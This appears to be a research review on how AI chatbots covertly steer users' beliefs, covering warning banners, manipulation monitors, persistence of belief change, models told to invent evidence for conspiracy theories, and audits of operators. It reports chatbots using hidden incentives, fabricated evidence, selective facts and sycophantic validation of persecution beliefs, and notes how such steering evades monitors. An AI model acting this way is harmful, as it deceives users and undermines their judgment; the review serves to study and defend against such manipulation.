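Naming the direction of a slant might help more with a chatbot that hides it, as the concealed bookseller did. The chatbot in this experiment usually argued against the participant's stated view, so most people could probably work out its direction from the first reply or two. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging, since a warning that put people off every AI answer would be a poor remedy.

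A longer lesson may also work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 people either watch a video on the history of AI or play a language model in training. The players predicted words, imitated model answers and picked the replies that a reward model would score higher. They also saw how a chatbot can use emotional appeals. Everyone then met a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to extract money for no stated cause, or recommended a "featured" hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among the players, although the confidence interval is wide, from 4% to 65%. In the hotel task, the players rated the chatbot as more ethical than the video watchers did, so a lower opinion of its ethics can't explain their resistance there.

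Warnings about flattery have been less effective. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a version that added that this can damage relationships and well-being. Both banners reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

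The confidence intervals don't rule out a small benefit of up to about 0.2 SD on people's sense of being in the right. But the warnings clearly changed what people thought of the chatbot more than what they thought of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which the banners did not reduce. A third banner, which only identified the chatbot as AI and not human, had no detectable effect on anything.

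The two sets of results are compatible if warnings work by making people argue. People who expect to be persuaded can look for flaws in the argument, but few look for flaws in the claim that they were right all along. The conversations that DiGiuseppe and Robison collected support the first half of this explanation. Participants who received the stronger of two messages saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party wrote more and argued more than those who received no message.

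But those participants were resisting good information. DiGiuseppe and Robison had instructed ChatGPT to remain truthful while correcting beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who strongly held such a belief, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. Democrats and Republicans were each told that the same chatbot was biased against their own side, and the warning weakened the correction in both parties.

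Suspicion therefore doesn't help people tell true claims from false ones, and an accusation of bias can itself steer them. A politician or a rival company could make such an accusation to keep followers away from a source that would correct them, much as members of Nguyen's echo chambers learn to distrust outsiders. The effect has limits, since even the stronger message left most of the correction in place.

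### Monitors that watch the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built an interface that identifies which replies to distrust, which a warning before the conversation can't do. They had 488 people seek everyday advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden incentive, closely based on the one in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag under each manipulative reply naming the kind of pressure it used. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed how it might influence the reader and which incentive it might serve.

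People moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the interface and 3.3 points with it. Those with the interface also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and were much less likely to think the chatbot meant well. But about 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Most of those who resisted argued with the advice or asked for something different, such as more specific suggestions.

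This is the largest protective effect in any of these experiments, but it depended on the interface reading a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, stating the tactic and incentive it intended to use. No operator with a hidden agenda would supply that plan. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment shows how much people benefit from accurate information about a chatbot's tactics, but not where they would get that information in practice.

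*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't use the chatbot's plan. A cartoon dog beside the conversation barks when a separate AI model detects one of five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and favouritism toward a brand. The researchers had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that behaved manipulatively at ten fixed points.

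| Help from the monitor | Followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts made a statistically significant difference, and they did so without making people measurably more aware of the manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and no form of help significantly changed how often people flagged these messages. At the end, people who had received the dismissable alerts rated the presence of manipulation at 3.1 out of 7, slightly below the 3.5 from people who had received no help.

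This odd result has several possible explanations. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in awareness. People may have seen no point in flagging a message that the dog had just barked at. They may also have taken the bark as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

In the group with dismissable alerts, the detector flagged about nine of the ten manipulative messages, but also about four of the 18 ordinary ones, so nearly a third of the alerts were probably false alarms. Some people may have become warier of every suggestion, good or bad. The measure in the table counts only the manipulative suggestions, so it can't rule this out.

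Poonsiriwong and colleagues are uneasy that their monitor changed people's choices without making them more aware. They call such a monitor "a second layer of persuasion" and warn that somebody with bad incentives could use it to steer people. It also has to read every message, so its owner could learn which users are easiest to influence. They want the monitor to run on the user's own device and independent auditors to check both it and the chatbot.

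Someone who installs a watchdog knows its purpose and wants that result, so a watchdog that works as described is not manipulative in the sense used here. It would be manipulative if the company that owned it made it warn users against a competitor's products. Smith and colleagues worry instead that a protective interface may make people feel safe talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would be better off leaving.

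### What helps people see a slant

The strength of the slant is the best-established influence on whether users notice it. The book experiment randomly assigned people to an open or a concealed persuader, and more of them noticed the open one. Smith and colleagues found the same pattern by accident when they interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their system. The chatbot was often so blatant that participants recognised the manipulation on their own and had little use for the interface. The researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment, and an operator can do the same.

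Labels also help people identify what a system is promoting. There is much weaker evidence that labels reduce the system's influence, at least when the chatbot keeps arguing for the labelled product.

Trust probably matters, but whether high trust makes a slant harder to see is still a guess. In the watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative suggestions (r = 0.22) and reported less manipulation afterwards (r = −0.33). Trusting people may be less watchful. But the researchers measured trust at the end, so people who noticed manipulation may have lost trust as a result. The experiments with banners and with DISARM show that telling people about a slant lowers their trust.

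A rival source should help by giving people something to compare the chatbot with. In the watchdog experiment, one choice was between two real hotels in Paris. The chatbot praised the one that cost more and had lower Google ratings, and participants could follow links to both listings. Half of those without a monitor still chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received dismissable alerts. The alerts may have led people to check the ratings. If so, a rival source helps mainly when something prompts people to use it, but this is also a guess. Even people who do compare can go wrong, as Barron and Fries's investors did.

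Knowing one's own starting point might help in a similar way. The gap between 10% and 30% in the writing experiment suggests that people judge balance against their existing opinions, so they have nothing to judge it against on a subject they have never thought about. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 experiment and its successors, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Memories of an earlier opinion can drift, so a written record should make a change of mind easier to see. It won't show whether the change was for the better, and forming a view first did not make Barron and Fries's investors more accurate.

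## Do the changed beliefs last?

A user who never notices the steering may still return to their old view after the conversation ends. Most experiments can't show whether this happens. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, notes that nearly all of them measured opinions immediately after the exchange and that longer follow-ups are rare. These follow-ups mainly measure persistence, the first test of lock-in. Much less is known about whether the beliefs resist contrary evidence or whether people stop encountering it.

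### Weeks and months later

The best-known follow-up comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds rebutting those reasons, while a control group discussed something unrelated. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second.

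In follow-ups ten days and two months after the first experiment, participants' beliefs had not changed significantly since the conversation. The confidence interval is consistent with a return of at most about two points toward their old beliefs over the two months. Even if the 14% who didn't complete the follow-up had all gone back to their old belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers posted corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and they still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, quoted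 in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, had also reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments.

Changes in political opinion have faded more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month after people in the UK had talked to GPT-4o about a political issue. Velez and colleagues arranged slanted conversations about social media, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

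The longest follow-up is of participants in the contests between AI systems and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 of them again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. In a separate experiment, AI had raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

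| Influence | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| AI argued against a conspiracy theory the person believed | Two months | Nearly all |
| GPT-4o argued for a political view | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Several AI models argued for a political view | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders argued for a political view | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
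| AI asked for a charitable donation | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear. The effect is small, though, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Effects also seem to fade more slowly over time, because if only 40% of an effect survived each month, practically nothing would be left after ten months. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

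An operator can make up for fading by repeating the conversation. Suppose a chatbot argues for the same view once a month, each conversation has the same effect, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. Eventually, the shift would be about 1.67 times the effect of a single conversation right after each one and would fall to about 0.67 times before the next, for as long as the conversations continued. A belief maintained this way would still fail the persistence test.

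It is unclear why the reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted so much better. GPT-4 Turbo responded to each person's own reasons, which may have left them with fewer reasons to return to their old belief. The new view was also usually closer to the truth, so whatever people read afterwards was more likely to support it. A false belief would get less of this support unless the person's other sources were slanted too.

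The conversations may also change how people judge later claims. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied people who held conspiratorial views about the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump in 2024. When a second attempt took place two months later, those who had had a five-turn conversation with an AI system were half as likely as the control group to believe conspiracy theories about it. An analysis of the conversations suggests that the AI system had encouraged caution and critical thinking as well as correcting facts. If a habit of caution can last for two months, a habit of misplaced distrust might too, but the experiment didn't test that.

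### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can also talk people into conspiracy theories, and whether a correction can reverse the effect. Its four experiments involved 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. An AI system then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes, and the participant rated their belief again.

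The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The instructions in both allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard version but instructed it to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Average change when arguing for the theory | Average change when arguing against it |
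|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |

When it was free to lie, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them, although fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. Very large changes were more often toward doubt. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

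The fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, agreed to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead.

People also rated the misleading model more favourably. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the case for the theory and by 0.37 after the case against it. The gap was small, and only marginally significant in the second experiment. In both experiments, participants also said the misleading model had better arguments and gave them more new information. The researchers suggest that it seemed less adversarial because people had chosen theories they already found partly credible. One sentence in the paper reports a pooled difference in the opposite direction, but this is probably a mistake, since the abstract and discussion both say that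 people preferred the misleading model.

Requiring accuracy cut the average increase in belief by about two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. But when the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It persuaded people by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context, so an accuracy rule limits this kind of steering without preventing it.

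Arguing for a theory had little effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the proportion who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, but none of the models significantly increased that proportion by arguing for one. This matters for the population-wide loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, which depends on people passing on what they have come to believe. However, the posts were hypothetical, and people might still repeat a belief in private or to a chatbot.

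### What the corrections show

The researchers then told everyone they had misled that the AI system might have used false or fabricated information. A new copy of GPT-4o, which could read the earlier conversation and the misleading chatbot's instructions, rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One person began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, reached 99% after talking to the misleading chatbot, and finished at 10% after the correction.

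On average, these beliefs did not meet the resistance test for lock-in. But they were only minutes old, and the participants had started out unsure. The correction also discredited the source of the false claims, which an ordinary news article might not do. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they had just learned that the researchers deceived them. And since every misled participant received the correction, the experiments can't show how much of the new belief would have faded without it.

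Some effect of the earlier persuasion may also have remained after the correction. People who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting belief in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. Those whom the AI system had misled and then corrected finished only 5.8 and 3.2 points below. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the correction dealt with particular false claims while the other conversations argued against the whole theory.

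The 2024 study gives some evidence about older beliefs. People who considered their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world were harder to persuade than others, but after a conversation that addressed their reasons, their belief still fell by about six points more than the control group's. This suggests that committed believers can respond to evidence.

A greater difficulty is that a real user may never get a correction. The researchers corrected each participant within minutes, addressing exactly the claims that person had heard. By a rough calculation from the first experiment, about 70% of misled people would need such a correction for average belief to return to its starting level, if nothing faded in the meantime, and the other 30% would still be as misled as before. An operator steering users on purpose would not send them this correction, so they would have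 to find one elsewhere.

### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

The choices people make while a system is influencing them may affect where they find information afterwards. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a field experiment with 4,965 active US users of the social network X, which ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a feed selected by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. About a quarter of the participants were using the chronological feed at the start. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it.

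Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed shifted views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and feelings toward the other party did not change.

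Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who moved to the chronological feed ended up 0.017 SD more conservative than those who kept the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. A small sample doesn't explain this result, since three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithm. Based on the published figures, any shift back toward liberal views was probably no larger than about 0.03 SD.

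Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and those who switched to it became more likely to follow such accounts. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would not have removed those posts, and people who did turn it off kept following much the same accounts as before.

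This is the best evidence that a system's influence on selection can outlast the system itself, because users turn its suggestions into choices of their own. It is still indirect evidence of lock-in. The researchers compared people who had already chosen different feeds. They did not turn the system on and then off for the same people, so they can't tell whether the 0.12 SD shift would have lasted. Differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the result, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might.

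X's users still saw opposing views. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often, but it showed Democrats more conservative political content. Users could also unfollow accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who left Facebook became less politically polarised. This suggests that some of social media's influence lasts only while people keep seeing the posts.

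### Repeated use of a personal assistant

A chatbot could reduce a user's contact with other views by replacing people who would disagree. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with an AI system for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the system had no personal information about them, another received summaries of their previous conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

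Over time, people felt closer to the AI system, saw it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. This happened with all three versions, so most of the change came from repeated use, not personalisation. On the first day, people welcomed the personalised versions' advice less than the non-personalised version's, but those using the questionnaire-based version had largely caught up by the fifth.

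After the five days, people who used the unpersonalised or memory-based version had become less comfortable seeking advice from acquaintances, friends and experts. Those who used the questionnaire-based version showed no such decline for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that draws on a lot of personal data feels more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a human adviser.

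This is relevant to whether people stop encountering contrary evidence, since friends and experts often supply it. But the finding concerns comfort, and the study didn't establish that anyone consulted other people less. Everyone used an AI system, so the study can't show how their answers would have changed without one. It also didn't measure contested beliefs or check whether the changes lasted beyond the fifth day.

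### What a direct test would need

A direct test of lock-in would randomly assign people to use either a steered or an unsteered AI system for several weeks. Researchers would then stop the steering, wait, and measure the beliefs again. Next, they would show a random half of each group contrary evidence from an ordinary source. If the evidence changed beliefs much less in the steered group than in the unsteered group, the steering would have made the belief resistant to contrary evidence. The researchers would also need to record which sources people used throughout the study, in case those in the steered group had stopped looking elsewhere, as people do in learning traps.

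None of these studies combines repeated influence, a real product, sources people chose themselves and a measure of how people respond to contrary evidence. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes close to the first, since its participants discussed the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same AI model over four weeks. The X experiment observed a real product and the sources people chose, and the conspiracy experiments measured the response to contrary evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues list the entrenchment of existing believers as a subject for future work.

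The social media test by Velez and colleagues may be the easiest to extend. It already had random assignment, a hidden slant and repeated follow-ups, so the researchers could have added evidence about the harms of social media to the last survey. By then, however, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so little of the change in belief remained to test. A direct test would probably need stronger or longer steering, which is harder to justify if the belief is false and might last. Researchers could reduce the risk by choosing a harmless belief or steering people toward a true one, but neither would show how firmly people hold on to a damaging falsehood.

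## How the influence is measured and audited

Nobody has yet tested lock-in directly, so claims about how far AI systems steer people rest on simpler measures. Each measure detects some kinds of influence and misses others, and two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

### What the measures capture

Most experiments measure belief shift, the change in a person's rating of a statement between the start and end of a conversation. It is easy to measure and compare across studies, but equal shifts don't imply equal influence. In the vaccine model, one favourable report takes someone from 50% to 60% confidence, while going from 89% to 99% takes about six. Undoing that second shift would also take about six contrary reports.

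The average shift in users' beliefs can hide a chatbot's influence. A sycophantic chatbot that moves half its users ten points up and the other half ten points down has an average effect of zero. Researchers can detect this influence by scoring each shift relative to the user's starting view.

Confidence ratings show whether a chatbot makes people more certain, but they mean little without a measure of accuracy. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, the group that lost the most confidence was also the most likely to find the rule.

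Some experiments record choices instead of opinions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* counted which books people picked, so the result didn't depend on what people said about their own views. But a choice doesn't reveal the belief behind it. Someone may have picked a sponsored book because the chatbot convinced them it was the best, or because they were in a hurry and it came up first.

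Qiu and colleagues tracked the diversity of what users write in WildChat. This diversity is measured across a whole population, so it can't show whether individuals are still open to changing their minds. If 100 people are evenly divided on a question, two of them picked at random will disagree about half the time, whether people in the group switch sides every week or haven't listened to the other side in years.

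Researchers can also study the AI system alone and count how often it attempts manipulation. A developer can do this before releasing a model, without putting anyone at risk. But attempts can fail, and a chatbot can influence people without doing anything that looks like an attempt.

### Attempts and successes

In the Google DeepMind evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues measured both attempts and successes. They tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictional. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

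- One group talked to a chatbot with a covert goal and an instruction to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal but an instruction not to deceive people or invent information.
- The control group had no chatbot and read a set of cards with short arguments, which also favoured one side.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or leaned toward the goal moved at least half of the remaining distance to the goal's end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. So a move from 49 to 51 can count as a flip, while a move from 60 to 79 doesn't count as strengthening. The percentages below come from the published counts.

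| Outcome | Goal and tactics | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

A control group is necessary because, without one, the chatbot would have seemed more influential on health than on finance. Among people who were neutral or already leaned toward the chatbot's preferred supplement, half strengthened that belief after talking to the version with only a covert goal, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. In finance, 42% strengthened their belief after talking to the same version, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. The chatbot therefore did about eight points worse than the cards on health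 but 25 points better on finance.

The control group read cards that were slanted too, so this comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how far people moved from what they would have believed if left alone. The researchers suspect that the health cards were unusually persuasive because they were written as focus group reviews.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people that compared chatbots with internet search. Both raised political knowledge equally. Comparing chatbots only with doing nothing would have shown that people learned something, but not that they could have learned as much from a search engine.

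Akbulut and colleagues counted attempts at manipulation by having a language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. The chatbot used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the covert goal. However, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy.

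People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, so some tactics may backfire. But this is only a correlation, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt because the user is already resisting. In the health studies, the version with the tactics flipped significantly more beliefs than the one without. Manipulation may therefore work better on some subjects than on others, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they couldn't check this.

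The counts are uncertain. The language model's labels matched those of outside experts 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human raters' labels only 57% of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline replies. Experts and laypeople also agreed no better than chance on a small sample of these replies. The eight tactics don't include the selective use of true facts, so a chatbot that cited only favourable research on social media, as one version did in the test by Velez and colleagues, could score close to zero.

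People's choices changed less than their beliefs. On policy, about 15% of people in each chatbot group donated some of their bonus to a campaign group that shared their final view, compared with 12% of those who read the cards. The difference was not statistically significant. On policy and health, people in India were more willing than people in other countries to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. This country comparison combines all three groups, including the one without a chatbot, so it may reflect a general readiness to sign up for things.

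### Comparing models

A developer that tests only its own model can't tell whether that model is unusually persuasive. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues at Yale compares seven models from four companies. In its second experiment, in November 2025, 6,157 Americans gave their view on a $15 minimum wage or on lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally. A chatbot then argued against that view, while a placebo group saw nothing political. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side exceeded the share in the placebo group.

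| Model | Told simply to persuade | Told to persuade with information | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude came first overall, but GPT-5 had the lowest estimate with the instruction to use information and the highest with the other instruction. The standard errors run from about two to five points, so chance could explain some of these gaps. However, the previous OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also did worse with the instruction to use information in the first experiment. An evaluator who tried only one instruction could therefore seriously underestimate what a model could do for an operator with an agenda, who would try many instructions and keep the best.

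The first experiment, with 12,988 people, also included a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds about college fees. The video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Reading the typical chatbot's 614 words takes longer than watching the video, so this comparison doesn't show which is more persuasive per minute or per dollar.

With only two issues, it is hard to know whether the models would rank the same way on others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested many more in experiments that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) carried out with four universities and research institutes. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* puts the total at more than 700 political issues.

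### From one conversation to a population

All these figures describe people who definitely had the conversation. To estimate the effect on everyone who uses a chatbot, an evaluator has to multiply:

average effect on users = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, about ten times that of the hidden instruction. Multiplying 0.36 by the 51% of people who heard the argument because of the instruction gives 0.18 SD, which is still about five times the instruction's actual effect. The estimate is too high because a passing remark had much less effect than a full conversation. Both the share of people who hear an argument and the effect of hearing it therefore need to be measured in everyday use.

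Exposure can be much higher just before a vote. A survey in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* found that 13% of eligible UK voters used conversational AI for political information in the week before the 2024 election. If each of them had one openly persuasive conversation, all in the same direction, and it shifted their support by 15 points, as in the American benchmark, support across the electorate would shift by about two points. If the operator supplied only a quarter of those conversations, the shift would be about half a point, which could decide a close election but is a thirtieth of the effect per conversation.

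### Searching real conversations

Anthropic has looked for harmful influence in everyday use of its own chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, in four steps:

1. A small model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.
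3. For moderate and severe cases, it looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief.
4. The models summarised and grouped the conversations, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that a belief had become distorted. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 48,000 of the second. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest share of any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

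The most common way of distorting beliefs was to validate what the user already thought, which Velez and colleagues didn't test. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others, which is a problem for any company that trains its models on user approval.

These rates are per conversation, so it is unclear how many people are affected. If severe cases occurred at random, about a third of users who have ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, would have at least one in a year. The cases are probably concentrated among far fewer people, some of whom may have dozens. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they can't tell how the cases are distributed among users.

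Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate could distort the count. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient with only four levels, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The count probably also misses some severe cases, because the first step lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations and many users never come back to report what they did.

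The study has no control group either. Someone who told Claude about a government plot may have already believed in it and might have become just as convinced without a chatbot. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common among conversations that users rated, but the researchers can't tell whether Claude changed or the people giving ratings did.

### Reviews of the evidence

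Combining many experiments reduces the role of chance. In November 2026, Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released the first version of the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated ("living") systematic review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials.

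That is about 13 times the effect of the hidden instruction in the field experiment. But the researchers who ran the review's nine trials arranged the conversations, so averaging the results doesn't account for whether people would have such conversations outside a trial. The chatbots were also arguing people out of conspiracy theories, so the figure is poor evidence of how well AI can talk people into false beliefs.

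A separate review of AI-generated misinformation by the International Panel on the Information Environment combines 60 results from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* says that in more recent studies, people judged AI-written text to be more accurate and credible but had become more sceptical of fake images and video. Credibility ratings don't measure whether people's beliefs changed, though finding a message credible is a step toward believing it.

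### Auditing an operator from outside

Outsiders can't usually run experiments on a company's users, but anyone can ask its chatbot questions. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits for this reason, because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. They didn't carry one out. An audit could work like this:

1. Write a fixed set of questions on subjects an operator might want to influence, along with some on unrelated subjects such as baseball.
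2. Ask each question many times in new conversations, because replies vary at random.
3. Repeat this every week and record which facts, arguments and sources appear.
4. Put the same questions to rival models. If they all change in the same week, the news is a likely cause. If only one changes, it deserves a closer look.
5. Repeat the test with user accounts that differ in a single detail, such as political identity, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* did.

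Detecting an edit that changes an AI system's replies doesn't take many questions. If the edit raised the share of replies that mention a certain policy from 5% to 15%, asking the same question about 140 times before the edit and 140 times after it would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. False alarms are a bigger problem. An auditor who tested 200 questions every week at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would expect about ten false alarms a week even if nothing had changed, and would have to retest those questions before accusing anyone.

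A weekly audit could have missed the Grok edit, which users noticed the same day. Running the audit hourly would make such an edit much harder to miss, but would cost more and produce more false alarms. A model update that isn't meant to influence users can also change a chatbot's answers. No audit of this kind can show who made an edit or why, or whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

When an AI system remembers its users, steering is harder to detect. The hidden instruction in the field experiment was to argue against each user's view of basic income, and a new account has no recorded view to argue against. Even with accounts that had recorded views, an auditor who averaged the answers could miss the steering, because arguments for basic income given to one user would cancel out arguments against it given to another. The auditor would need to build up accounts with different histories and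 compare the answers they receive.

Long conversations are even harder to audit. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of severe cases in which Claude validated, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, users' increasingly elaborate beliefs that they were being watched or persecuted. A test that asked only a single question might have missed this, because Claude might have answered sensibly. Auditors also can't test every path, since a user with three possible replies at each of 20 turns could take about 3.5 billion routes.

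Auditors can use a language model to play the user, but real people behave differently. When Akbulut and colleagues tried this, the version of Gemini given only a covert goal used manipulative tactics in 22.3% of its replies to simulated users, compared with 8.8% of its replies to real participants. Simulated users may still be good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot, but they can't establish how often either version manipulates real people.

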